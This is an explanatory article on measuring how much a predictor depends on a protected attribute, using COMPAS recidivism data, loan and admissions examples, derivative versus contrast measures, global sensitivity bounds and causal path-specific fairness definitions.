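# Derivative and contrast measures of how much a predictor depends on a protected attribute

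## Protected attributes and the ways a predictor can depend on them

Derivative and contrast measures quantify how strongly a predictor depends on a protected attribute. A predictor here is a fixed function that takes the features recorded about a person and returns a score, a probability or a decision, such as a credit rating, the chance that a defendant will reoffend, or a yes or no to a loan application. A protected attribute is a feature whose influence on such decisions is restricted by law or ethics. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) cites the example of Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects people against discrimination by age, sex and race, among other grounds. The measures belong to the field of fairness in machine learning, which studies how to define bias in predictors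 and how to build less biased ones.

Protected attributes differ in the values they can take. A binary attribute has two values, and most files record sex this way. A categorical attribute has several unordered values, such as the labels a county sheriff's office uses for race. A continuous attribute, of which age is the standard example, can take any value in a range, and the difference between two values is meaningful, such as the ten years between ages 30 and 40.

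Analysts can choose whether to treat some protected attributes as continuous or categorical. Störck and colleagues point out that social scientists often work with race as a percentage, the share of a community's population that belongs to a group, and that fairness researchers then divide that percentage into categories. Analysts often divide age into categories too, even though most of the difficulty in measuring it comes from its being continuous.

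### Three questions about dependence

A predictor can depend on sex in at least three senses. The direct effect is the change in the output when the sex entry is changed and every other entry stays the same. If the person had been of the other sex all along, features that sex influences, such as pay or occupation, might also have been different. The indirect effect is the part of the change in output that comes through those features. The group gap is the difference between the average output for women and the average output for men, whatever the reason for it, and a regulator could calculate it from a spreadsheet alone.

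These come apart easily. Take an invented lender that approves anyone with a monthly income of at least 2,500 and never looks at sex.

| Applicant | Sex | Monthly income | Decision | Decision with the sex entry swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 1,900 | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | woman | 2,200 | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | woman | 2,400 | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | woman | 3,100 | approve | approve |
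| 5 | man | 2,300 | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | man | 2,700 | approve | approve |
| 7 | man | 3,000 | approve | approve |
| 8 | man | 3,600 | approve | approve |

The last two columns are identical, so the direct effect is zero. The lender still approves 75% of men and 25% of women, a group gap of 50 percentage points.

The table can't show whether the gap includes an indirect effect, because the same eight rows could arise in different ways, and telling them apart requires knowing something about the town. If employers there pay women less because they are women, then applicant 3 would have earned more as a man, the lender would have approved her, and the gap is at least partly an indirect effect. But if the branch stands next to a women's college and most of its female customers are students, sex need not have lowered anybody's income, and the gap reflects who happened to apply.

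A zero gap does not rule out a direct effect either. A lender that requires women to earn 500 more than men would show no gap if its female applicants happened to earn 500 more than its male applicants.

A university admissions case has the same structure as the loan table. Men who applied to Berkeley in the 1970s were 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) reproduce that gap with a simplified model in which the admissions office ignores gender. In their model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and everyone else applies to arts departments, which admit 10%. Men then have a 59% chance of admission and women a 45% chance. The direct effect of gender is zero, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the choice of department.

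Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, called fairness through unawareness, forces the attribute's direct effect to zero. But other features can carry the same information, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes, so the predictor can still depend on the attribute indirectly.

### Statistical parity

Statistical parity is an early and intuitive fairness condition on the group gap. A predictor satisfies it when its output is independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this means that both groups get a yes equally often. The survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020) gives two ways to measure a departure from parity. One is the difference between the two approval rates, which is 50 percentage points in the loan table. The other is their ratio, which is 33% for the lender. The ratio connects to the "80 percent rule" in US disparate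 impact law, under which each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

Pessach and Shmueli list two drawbacks of statistical parity. A perfectly accurate predictor violates it whenever the real outcomes differ between the groups. Enforcing it may also require a decision-maker to treat two similar people differently because they belong to different groups, which some laws forbid. A third drawback, seen in the Berkeley model, is that the gap alone doesn't show how it arose.

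Statistical parity is harder to check when the attribute is continuous. For age, it would require the outputs to have the same distribution at every age, and few datasets contain many people of exactly the same age. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of the overall statistical dependence between the attribute and the output. These measures give a single number for the whole range, and according to *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), they do not identify which groups the predictor affects more or less.

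### The COMPAS data

Much of the evidence in this field comes from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of recidivism, or reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores that the county gave to defendants awaiting trial in 2013 and 2014, matched them with court and jail records, and published the result. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and its two-year file covers 7,214 people.

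Some researchers use the COMPAS data to study the scores that COMPAS itself produced, while others train new predictors of re-arrest on the same people. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) do the latter in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, with age, sex, race, number of prior offences and charge degree as features.

The file also overstates recidivism. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had already reoffended, which left 998 recidivists too many. The recidivism rate is 45.1% in the published file and 36.2% after his correction. The mistake doesn't change the COMPAS scores, but it matters for anyone who trains a new predictor on the outcome. Edström and colleagues very likely used the inflated outcome in their experiments, because they report a rate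 of 47% among the African-American and Caucasian defendants they kept, which matches ProPublica's uncorrected counts for those two groups (2,867 of 6,150).

### Causal diagrams, paths and business necessity

Distinguishing an indirect effect from a mere association requires assumptions about which variables influence which others, and a causal diagram records those assumptions. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may help to determine the second. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules that influence out. A double-headed arrow connects two variables that are associated for reasons the diagram doesn't specify.

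A path is a chain of arrows. Edström and colleagues use a small recidivism example with four variables, which are age, race, prior offences and reoffending. Age has a direct path to reoffending, which is a single arrow, and an indirect path through prior offences. Older people have had more time to acquire a record, and the record helps to predict reoffending. Race has the same two paths, but its arrow into prior offences may represent something more troubling, such as bias in policing.

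The same kind of diagram can describe a predictor instead of the real outcome. The arrows into the predictor are easy to establish, because anyone with access to it can list its inputs, change their values, and rerun it. The arrows among the features are claims about the world, which rerunning the predictor cannot test.

A predictor can also depend on a protected attribute through a double-headed arrow, which links two variables that are correlated though neither causes the other. Race and age are linked this way in the Broward data, where the median African-American defendant was 27 at the assessment and the median Caucasian defendant was 33. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried a rule that predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule doesn't use race, but among people who were not re-arrested,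 the share it wrongly flagged was about 10 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for Caucasians.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more. Disparate impact can be defended on grounds of business necessity, under which the law may permit a variable associated with the protected attribute if it is relevant to the task. In the recidivism example, Edström and colleagues treat prior offences as a business necessity. The predictor may therefore reproduce the paths from age and race that run through prior offences, but not the direct paths. Statistical parity doesn't separate these paths. Because age and race are both related to prior offences, a designer who insists on parity has to give up prior offences altogether.

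What counts as a business necessity cannot be determined from the data. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, analyse the same Broward file with an imagined court that permits differences due to age and sex but forbids those that run from race through prior offences and charge degree. Edström and colleagues make nearly the reverse choice, forbidding the direct influence of age and permitting prior offences. Both choices are coherent, but a measured dependence on age would be acceptable under the first and a violation under the second.

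Plečko and Bareinboim also divide the racial gap in the COMPAS predictions into parts, with white defendants as the baseline and everyone else as the comparison group:

| Part of the gap | COMPAS predictions | Actual re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 6.0 points | about 0 |
| Through juvenile offences, prior offences and charge degree | 7.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Through the association of race with age and sex | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |

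The parts add up to about 17 points for the predictions and 8 for re-arrest. The 6-point direct effect does not prove that COMPAS uses race as an input, because "direct" here only means "not through the features in the file". COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. If race is associated with those answers, the direct effect includes their contribution. A direct effect is always relative to a list of features, and that list is incomplete for a predictor that nobody outside the company can rerun. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most once one accounts for age and criminal history, because adding race to their models of the score barely improved the fit.

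### Why a continuous attribute forces a choice

All the numbers so far are contrast measures, which use the difference between the predictions at two values of the attribute or between two groups. A derivative measure uses the rate at which the prediction changes with the attribute, for instance in points of risk score per year of age. This choice is separate from the three questions above, since either kind of measure can be used for a direct effect, an indirect effect or a gap.

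The contrast is the obvious measure for a binary attribute because there is only one pair of values to compare, with no values in between over which to measure a rate of change. Age has no obvious pair to compare. The 53 whole-year ages from 18 to 70 form 1,378 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ages. Edström and colleagues give this as their reason for using derivatives.

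One option is to divide age into bands, as ProPublica did in its regression, with bands for under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. This treats defendants aged 26 and 44 as if they were the same age, but puts a person in a different group when they turn 25.

Picking a single pair of ages is no safer, because the contrast depends on the pair. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw COMPAS score for general recidivism as linear in age. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct this relationship and conjecture that the score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. If they are right, the contrast between a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old is 0.56, while the contrast between a 55-year-old and a 65-year-old is 0.21, although both pairs are ten years apart.

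## Choosing between a rate of change and a difference

A predictor f(a, x) takes the protected attribute a and all the other features x. Plotting one person's prediction against a, with x held fixed, gives a curve. A derivative measure uses the slope of that curve, and a contrast measure uses the difference in height between two of its points. Only a changes along the curve, so both measures describe the direct effect.

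### Definitions and units

The derivative at a point, f′(a, x), is the limit of [f(a + h, x) − f(a, x)] / h as the step h shrinks to zero. The contrast between two values a0 and a1 is f(a1, x) − f(a0, x). Each person has their own derivative and contrast, so a single number for a population has to be an average, taken over either the signed values or their absolute values.

| Measure | Formula | Unit, for a probability that depends on age |
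|---|---|---|
| Derivative at a point | f′(a, x) | probability per year |
| Signed average derivative | mean of f′(A, X) | probability per year |
| Absolute average derivative | mean of abs f′(A, X) | probability per year |
| Contrast | f(a1, x) − f(a0, x) | total change in probability |
| Signed average contrast | mean of f(a1, X) − f(a0, X) | total change in probability |
| Absolute average contrast | mean of abs [f(a1, X) − f(a0, X)] | total change in probability |

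Here A and X are the attribute and other features of a randomly chosen person. The average derivative uses each person's own age, whereas the average contrast uses the same two ages for everyone.

Statisticians often call the signed average derivative the average marginal effect. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines it this way for a continuous feature and gives a separate definition for a binary one. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) points out that "marginal effect" can also mean the change in a prediction after a fixed step, so readers of a phrase like "the marginal effect of age" have to check which one the writer computed.

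A contrast compares predictions at two values of a variable, which the analyst must choose. *Counterfactual comparisons*, a chapter of Vincent Arel-Bundock's textbook *Model to Meaning* (2026), lists the usual choices: an increase of one unit or one standard deviation, a move from the lowest value to the highest, or a move between two values of special interest. The analyst can also divide the two predictions instead of subtracting them. The chapter uses an experiment that offered some people money to collect the result of an HIV test. For one type of participant, the money raises the predicted probability of collecting the result by 46.5 percentage points, to about 2.5 times the probability without it.

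The point at which a derivative is evaluated can matter just as much. *Slopes*, another chapter of the same book, models how the probability of collecting the result falls with distance from the test centre. The slope for an imaginary participant with average features is −0.024 per unit of distance. The average of the real participants' slopes is −0.052, more than twice as steep.

A derivative depends on the units of the attribute and a contrast does not, which affects what one can compare. Switching from years to decades multiplies every derivative by ten and leaves every contrast unchanged. A nonlinear change of scale can have a more extreme effect. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) considers the sum of two features that each follow a standard normal distribution, so the derivative with respect to each feature is 1 everywhere. Replacing each feature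 by its percentile rank makes the mean squared derivative infinite, because near the extremes a tiny change in rank corresponds to a very large change in value. Everyone's prediction stays the same, and so does the contrast between any two people's values.

A derivative for age and a contrast for sex aren't comparable until someone chooses an age difference to multiply the derivative by. If a prediction falls by 0.02 per year of age and differs by 0.05 between men and women, sex matters more than a two-year age difference but less than a three-year one.

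### Converting one into the other

For a smooth predictor, the contrast is the integral of the derivative:

f(a1, x) − f(a0, x) = ∫ f′(t, x) dt, with t running from a0 to a1.

The contrast is the length of the step times the average slope over that step. If f is linear in a, the slope is constant, so the contrast is (a1 − a0) times the derivative. The two measures then differ only in units, which is why Edström and colleagues describe contrasts as discrete derivatives, up to division by the increment.

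If f is curved, an analyst who knows only the slope at a0 will make an error by extending it in a straight line to a1. Let M be the largest size of the second derivative between a0 and a1. The slope at t then differs from the slope at a0 by at most M(t − a0), and adding up those differences from a0 to a1 gives

abs [ f(a1, x) − f(a0, x) − (a1 − a0) f′(a0, x) ] ≤ ½ M (a1 − a0)².

Doubling the step quadruples the largest possible error.

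The integral identity holds if the derivative exists at every point and is integrable, but a derivative that exists at almost every point isn't enough. Roustant and colleagues give the Cantor function as a counterexample. It rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

Many lenders use decision trees, whose predictions stay flat and then jump. Scholbeck and colleagues fit a tree to data in which the outcome depends on the square of a single feature. When the feature is −2.5, the tree's derivative is zero, but a one-unit step crosses a jump and changes the prediction. Random forests and boosted trees behave the same way, as does any yes-or-no decision based on a cut-off. We should expect such a predictor to have an average derivative of zero whether or not it depends on age, so a zero average is not evidence of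 fairness.

### A worked example with age

Suppose a predictor computes the probability of re-arrest as the logistic function of x − 0.08(age − 40), where x is a single number that summarises the rest of a person's record. The logistic function turns any number z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). We want to know how the predictions for two 40-year-olds, one with x = 0 and one with x = 3, would change at age 60.

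| | x = 0 | x = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at 40 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.726 |
| Prediction at 60 | 0.168 | 0.802 | 0.485 |
| Contrast | −0.332 | −0.150 | −0.241 |
| Derivative at 40, per year | −0.0200 | −0.0036 | −0.0118 |
| 20 times the derivative | −0.400 | −0.072 | −0.236 |

The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of one half. The person with x = 0 starts there, and the slope flattens as they age, so the derivative at 40 overstates the fall by a fifth. The person with x = 3 starts on the flat upper part of the curve and moves towards the steep part, so the derivative gives less than half of the real fall. The averages of the two measures differ by only 0.005 because these opposite errors, of 0.068 and 0.078, nearly cancel. An auditor who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the two measures are interchangeable here.

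The error bound is about 0.123 for a 20-year step, and the actual errors are a little over half of that. For a 10-year step, the bound is 0.031 and the actual errors are 0.010 and 0.016. Taking the slope at the middle of the interval also reduces the error a lot. Twenty times the derivative at age 50 is −0.342 for x = 0 and −0.144 for x = 3, both within about 0.01 of the contrast.

The two averages can also differ because the average derivative depends on people's actual ages. If the person with x = 3 is 60, their derivative at that age is −0.0127, and the average derivative becomes −0.0163, or −0.327 when multiplied by 20. The average contrast between 40 and 60 is still −0.241, since it sets everyone to the same two ages.

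Because of such errors, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend that analysts abandon derivatives and report differences instead. They argue that interpreting a derivative requires a step size, although computing one does not. A reader who sees "−0.02 per year" will extrapolate along a straight line over some number of years, whereas a difference gives the exact change for the step it refers to.

Edström and colleagues prefer derivatives, and their goal is for age to have zero direct influence at every age. This argument doesn't really apply to that goal, since extrapolating from a slope that is zero everywhere involves no error. It does apply once a designer accepts a small nonzero slope, because someone then has to work out how much that slope amounts to over 20 years.

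Differences have a drawback too, since they don't show the curve's shape between the endpoints. A fall of 0.332 between ages 40 and 60 could be steady or happen all at once at 50, and the contrast would be the same. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a non-linearity measure next to it, which works like the R² of a regression. It compares the curve's squared distance from a straight line between the two endpoints with its squared distance from its own mean, and a value of 1 means that the curve is straight. The measure is about 0.97 for x = 0 and 0.85 for x = 3. Even with a value of 0.97, the slope at 40 was a fifth too steep, so a high value does not justify using the derivative at one end of the interval.

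A large change in the protected attribute can also move the input into a region with no data. If a 20-year-old's age is changed to 60 and the rest of their record is kept the same, the resulting difference may reflect only extrapolation, whereas a derivative at their actual age depends on the predictor's behavior near a real person's record.

### Signed and absolute averages

A signed average can be zero for a predictor that depends heavily on age. Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 per year of age for homeowners and falls by 0.01 per year for tenants, and half of the applicants own their homes. The signed average derivative and the signed average contrast between ages 40 and 60 are both zero, although every applicant's score changes by 0.2 over those twenty years. Taking absolute values before averaging shows the dependence, giving 0.01 per year for the derivative and 0.2 for the contrast.

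Engineers encountered this problem long before fairness researchers did, in global sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a computer model affects its output. An early screening method by Morris averaged signed slopes. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009) explain in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* that this average can be close to zero for an influential input if the output rises in some regions and falls in others. Campolongo and colleagues revised Morris's method to average absolute values.

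Effects can also cancel within a single person's curve. For example, an insurer's risk score might be 0.0004(age − 45)² for customers aged 20 to 70. The score falls from 0.25 at age 20 to zero at 45, then rises back to 0.25 at 70. If customers are spread evenly over these ages, the signed average derivative is zero and the absolute average is 0.01 per year. The contrast between 20 and 70 is zero for everyone, so taking its absolute value changes nothing. Absolute values prevent effects from cancelling across people in both measures, but only the absolute derivative captures changes that reverse between the endpoints of a contrast.

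The sign is still worth reporting, because a regulator who asks whether older people get worse predictions needs to know the direction. Reporting both averages also shows whether the attribute moves everyone's prediction in the same direction. If they have the same size, it does, as in the re-arrest example, where both are 0.0118 per year. If the signed average is much smaller, the attribute raises some people's predictions and lowers others'.

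In that case it makes sense to split the population. Scholbeck and colleagues do this automatically, using a regression tree to find subgroups whose members have similar effects, and report one average per subgroup. In the lender example, splitting homeowners from tenants would recover the two slopes exactly. Arel-Bundock splits the participants in the HIV experiment by hand and gets an average slope of −0.082 per unit of distance for those without the money and −0.043 for those with it.

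### What a zero implies

Since fairness conditions usually require something to be zero, it is important to know how much each kind of zero establishes.

| What is zero | What follows | What can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| One person's derivative, at every value from a0 to a1 | Every contrast within the interval is zero for that person, if the predictor is smooth | The prediction changes outside the interval |
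| The derivative at the observed points only | Nothing about the values in between | Large contrasts between observed points |
| One contrast | The slopes between the two values average to zero | The slope is nonzero almost everywhere |
| Every contrast in an interval | The prediction is constant there, and so the derivative is zero | The prediction changes outside the interval |
| A signed average | Rises and falls balance | Every individual effect is large |

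The first row follows from the integral identity. Edström and colleagues use the strong version of the condition, which requires the derivative to be zero at every value of the attribute and for every kind of person. They prove that if a predictor meets this condition along every causal path from the attribute to the prediction, it has no direct or indirect contrast between any two values of the attribute.

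Analysts usually evaluate the derivative only at the points in a dataset, where it can be zero even if the prediction depends on the protected attribute. For example, the predictor 0.01[age − sin(2π·age)/(2π)] has slope 0.01[1 − cos(2π·age)], which is zero at every whole number. If a dataset records age in whole years, the derivative is zero for every person in it, yet the prediction rises by 0.01 a year, or 0.2 between 40 and 60. A neural network is unlikely to learn such a function by accident, but a training method that penalises the slope only at whole-year ages wouldn't penalise this one.

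A simpler case is Rudin and colleagues' rule that flags only people aged 24 or under. The slope is zero at every age except exactly 25, where it is undefined. Any average derivative would be zero, although age alone determines the prediction. The contrast between ages 24 and 25 is as large as possible, but the contrast between 30 and 60 is zero, so an auditor who compared only 30 and 60 would also miss the dependence.

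A single contrast can also miss dependence in a smooth predictor. The insurer's curve gives the same score at ages 20 and 70, so the contrast between them is zero, although the slope is nonzero at every age except 45.

### A bound on squared contrasts

Squaring the two measures leads to a guarantee that small derivatives mean small contrasts. Suppose A and A′ are two ages drawn independently and evenly from an interval of length L, and a person's other features X stay the same. Then

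½ · mean of [f(A, X) − f(A′, X)]² ≤ (L²/π²) · mean of f′(A, X)².

Sobol’ and Kucherenko proved this for an interval of length 1, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) gives the constant for any length. Dividing the left side by the total variance of the predictions gives the total Sobol’ index, the share of the variance that involves the attribute, alone or in combination with other features.

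For two independent draws from the same distribution, half the mean squared difference equals the variance, so for each person the left side is the variance of their curve over the interval. Once its mean is subtracted, the curve can be written as a sum of cosine waves, each with a whole number k ≥ 1 of half-waves in the interval. The mean squared slope of each wave is k²π²/L² times its mean squared height. That factor is smallest for k = 1, so the mean squared slope of the whole curve is at least π²/L² times its variance. Averaging over people gives the inequality.

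No smaller constant would work, because the two sides are equal for a curve that is exactly one half-wave. For a straight line, the right side is 22% higher than the left, since the exact factor is L²/12 instead of L²/π². In the re-arrest example with x = 0 and ages from 40 to 60, the left side is 0.0095 and the right side is 0.0115. For the insurer's U-shaped score, the left side is 0.0056 and the right side is 0.034, six times as high.

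For ages from 18 to 70, L is 52, and taking square roots of the bound shows that the root-mean-square contrast between two random ages is at most 23.4 times the root-mean-square derivative. If the root-mean-square derivative is 0.001 per year, the root-mean-square contrast can't be above 0.024. An auditor who finds derivatives that small can conclude that typical contrasts are small too, though the contrast for a rare pair of ages could still be larger.

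Large derivatives do not guarantee large contrasts. A curve that goes up and down quickly has large slopes and small contrasts, and so does one that is flat for most of the interval and steep at the end. Sobol’ and Kucherenko analyze the power curve t^m on the interval from 0 to 1. The mean squared derivative is 12 times the variance when m = 1, and their formula gives about 134 times when m = 10.

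They also construct a function of four inputs in which two inputs have the same total Sobol' index, 0.289, but derivative-based bounds of 0.354 and 0.938. The input with the larger bound enters the function through a fifth power. Derivatives are thus good for identifying unimportant inputs but less reliable for ranking the important ones. The two measures can likewise rank whole models in opposite orders.

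If the size of the derivative stays between c and C everywhere, half the mean squared contrast has a lower bound as well as an upper one, and lies between c²L²/12 and C²L²/12. For x = 0, the slope falls from 0.020 per year at age 40 to 0.011 at age 60, so half the mean squared contrast must lie between 0.0042 and 0.0133. Its actual value is 0.0095.

Kucherenko and Iooss also describe a version that gives more weight to slopes in the middle of the interval. It replaces the right side with the mean of ½(a − lowest)(highest − a) f′(a, x)². This version is exact for straight lines, and for the insurer's curve it overshoots by a factor of three instead of six.

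#### When ages are not uniform

Defendants' ages aren't spread evenly, and the constant depends on their distribution. For a normal distribution the constant is the variance, and the two sides are equal when the predictor is a straight line. For an exponential distribution with rate λ it is 4/λ². Mathematicians call results of this kind Poincaré inequalities. Roustant and colleagues show that the constant is never smaller than the variance of the attribute, and they give a numerical method for computing it when the distribution is cut off at both ends, as it usually is for age.

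The original theory also assumes that the features are independent. That is rarely true of a protected attribute, and drawing ages independently of x produces combinations of age and x that never occur. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) adapts Sobol’ indices to fairness and addresses this problem by defining four indices for each feature. Two include influence that comes through correlations with other features, and two exclude it. In one example, the predictor uses only a second feature, which the first partly determines. The first feature's index is then positive if correlations count and zero if they don't. The same would be true of sex if a lender looked only at income and income depended partly on sex.

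Positive and negative effects can also cancel in a first-order index. When a predictor multiplies two independent features that are both centred on zero, each feature has a first-order index of zero and a total index of 1. The first-order index is zero because it averages effects over the other feature before squaring them. The total index squares them before averaging, which prevents the cancelling.

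### Why the bound fails for a binary attribute

A binary attribute has no values between 0 and 1 for a slope to describe. Software can still compute a derivative at 0 and at 1, because a neural network will accept 0.3 as an entry for sex. But the result depends on how the network happens to behave at values that no person has.

Suppose a predictor is the logistic function of 20(s − 0.5), where s is 0 for men and 1 for women and the population is evenly split. The prediction is 0.00005 for men and 0.99995 for women, so changing s moves it across almost its whole range. Two random draws of s differ half the time, so half the mean squared contrast is about 0.25. But the slope at both 0 and 1 is only 0.0009. For the inequality to hold, the constant would have to be about 300,000, and increasing the 20 raises it without limit. The derivative can also overstate the dependence. The function s(1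 − s) has slopes of 1 and −1 at the two values, but its contrast is zero.

A continuous attribute with a gap in its distribution has the same problem. Roustant and colleagues give an example where the attribute is spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the function equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The function rises only in the gap, so the mean squared derivative is zero and no constant makes the inequality hold. Similarly, a bank that served only students under 25 and pensioners over 65 could treat the two groups very differently even though the derivative was zero at every customer's age.

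The contrast is therefore the measure to use for sex and for race recorded in categories. Edström and colleagues recommend contrasts for discrete features even though their own method relies on derivatives, and Arel-Bundock's software automatically switches to contrasts when a predictor is categorical.

Age in whole years is also discrete, but the gaps are short, and the error bound shows whether they matter. In the re-arrest example, the slope at one birthday is within 0.0003 of the change by the next. For the sine curve, which is flat at every whole number, the bound is 0.03, three times the yearly rise that the derivative missed.

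## Deciding which influence counts: measures along causal paths

The derivatives and contrasts in the previous section measure only direct effects. Measuring the attribute's influence through other features requires a model of how those features would change if the attribute changed.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation. The equation computes the variable from its parents, which are the variables with an arrow into it, and from a background variable that stands for everything outside the model. Edström and colleagues test their method on a small model that also makes a good worked example. A is the protected attribute, W is a feature that A influences, Z is a feature that shares a hidden cause H with A, and Y is the outcome:

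A = H + U_A

Z = H + U_Z

W = A + U_W

Y = −A + Z + W + U_Y

H, U_A, U_Z and U_W are independent standard normal variables, and U_Y is independent noise.

Intervening on A means replacing its equation with a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes how to do this for a particular person by first inferring their background variables from what is known about them.

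For someone with A = 1, Z = 0.5, W = 1.5 and Y = 1.2, the equations imply that U_W = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.2. If A had been 3, W would have been 3.5. Z would still have been 0.5, because A doesn't influence it. Y would have been −3 + 0.5 + 3.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, the same as before.

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a change in A is passed along only one path. Let Y(a, W(a′)) be the outcome when A equals a in the equation for Y, but W has the value it would have if A were a′. For this person, Y(3, W(1)) is −0.8, so the direct path lowers the outcome by 2. Y(1, W(3)) is 3.2, so the path through W raises it by 2. The total effect is zero because these two effects cancel.

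### Paths whose effect cannot be estimated

Y(3, W(1)) is unobservable because it gives one person two values of A at once, so estimating its average requires assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses three: every attribute value occurs among people of every kind, no hidden causes confound the relevant pairs of variables, and certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds. No experiment can check the third assumption, because the same person can't be observed in more than one of those worlds.

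Even this isn't enough for some paths. Suppose age influences income, income influences both savings and loan default, and savings influence default. A regulator permits the path from age through income and savings to default, but forbids the path from age through income directly to default. To isolate the permitted path, we must set income to the value it would have at one age in the equation for savings, and at another age in the equation for default. We observe each person's income at only one age, so we can't tell from the data how the two values are related.

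*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes this contradiction and gives the usual name, recanting witness, for a variable like income here. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that when the diagram has no hidden variables, data can identify a path-specific effect if and only if the effect has no recanting witness.

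Derivatives avoid this conflict because the two incomes both approach the person's actual income as the change in age shrinks to zero. If all the variables are continuous and there is no confounding, an analyst can in principle estimate the average derivative along a path even when the contrast along that path cannot be estimated.

### Direct, indirect and spurious contrasts

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid most of these difficulties by grouping the paths into three bundles. Their standard fairness model has a binary protected attribute A, confounders Z that A doesn't influence, mediators W that it may influence, and an outcome Y. The model assumes no hidden confounding beyond the link between A and Z, so all three effects can be computed from observational data. The table applies their definitions to the worked example, comparing a0 = 0 with a1 = 1. Y(a1) means Y(a1, W(a1)).

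| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | mean of Y(a1, W(a0)) − Y(a0), among people with A = a0 | −1 |
| Indirect | mean of Y(a1, W(a0)) − Y(a1), among people with A = a0 | −1 |
| Spurious | mean of Y(a1) among people with A = a0, minus its mean among people with A = a1 | −0.5 |

The group gap equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. In this example, the gap is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because they are measured in the opposite direction, from a1 to a0. The spurious effect exists because people with a higher A have a higher Z, by half a unit on average.

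A predictor satisfies causal statistical parity if all three effects on its output are zero. Earlier work on path-specific fairness also set forbidden effects to zero, but left the permitted ones unconstrained. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the influence along a permitted path should be as large for the prediction as it is for the real outcome. They call this causal predictive parity, meaning that a contrast has the same value for the prediction as for the outcome.

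The name comes from predictive parity, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group. A predictor that has learned the true outcome probabilities from all the features satisfies it. No predictor can satisfy both predictive and statistical parity, except in degenerate cases. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two conditions as ends of a spectrum. Every effect on the prediction must be zero if business necessity covers no path, and must equal the corresponding effect on the outcome if it covers every path.

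They tried this on the Broward County data, using the earlier example of an imagined court that permits the association of race with age and sex but forbids the other paths. Their new predictor had a direct effect of −0.7 points and an indirect effect of −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. Its spurious effect was −2.8 points, compared with −3.2 for actual re-arrest. However, passing this audit only means that a statistical test found no violation, and a predictor passes more easily on a smaller dataset because the margins of error are wider.

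Matching the outcome becomes harder when a cut-off turns a score into a decision. Suppose the true risk is 49% for everyone in one group and 51% for everyone in another. A cut-off at 50% turns this 2-point difference in risk into a 100-point difference in decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore splits business necessity into a weak form, under which the score may reproduce the real difference but the cut-off may not add to it, and a strong form, under which the cut-off may also amplify the difference.

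### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known causal definition treats all causal paths together. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with given features, the distribution of predictions would be the same had the protected attribute taken any other value and all downstream features changed with it. A predictor that uses only variables the attribute doesn't influence is automatically fair in this sense.

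Their red car example shows how deleting the attribute can make an insurance price depend on race. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively. In a linear version, let the preference for red be R = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is race, and let the accident rate be U. A regression on R and A gives R − A, which equals U, so a person's race does not affect their price. If U and A are independent with equal variance, a regression on R alone gives ½(U + A), so race does affect the price.

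In the fair price R − A, race has a direct effect of −1, which cancels its effect through the car. To charge this price, an insurer would have to enter race into the formula, which a rule against disparate treatment may forbid. Counterfactual fairness thus restricts the total effect of race, whereas path-based definitions restrict the effect along each path.

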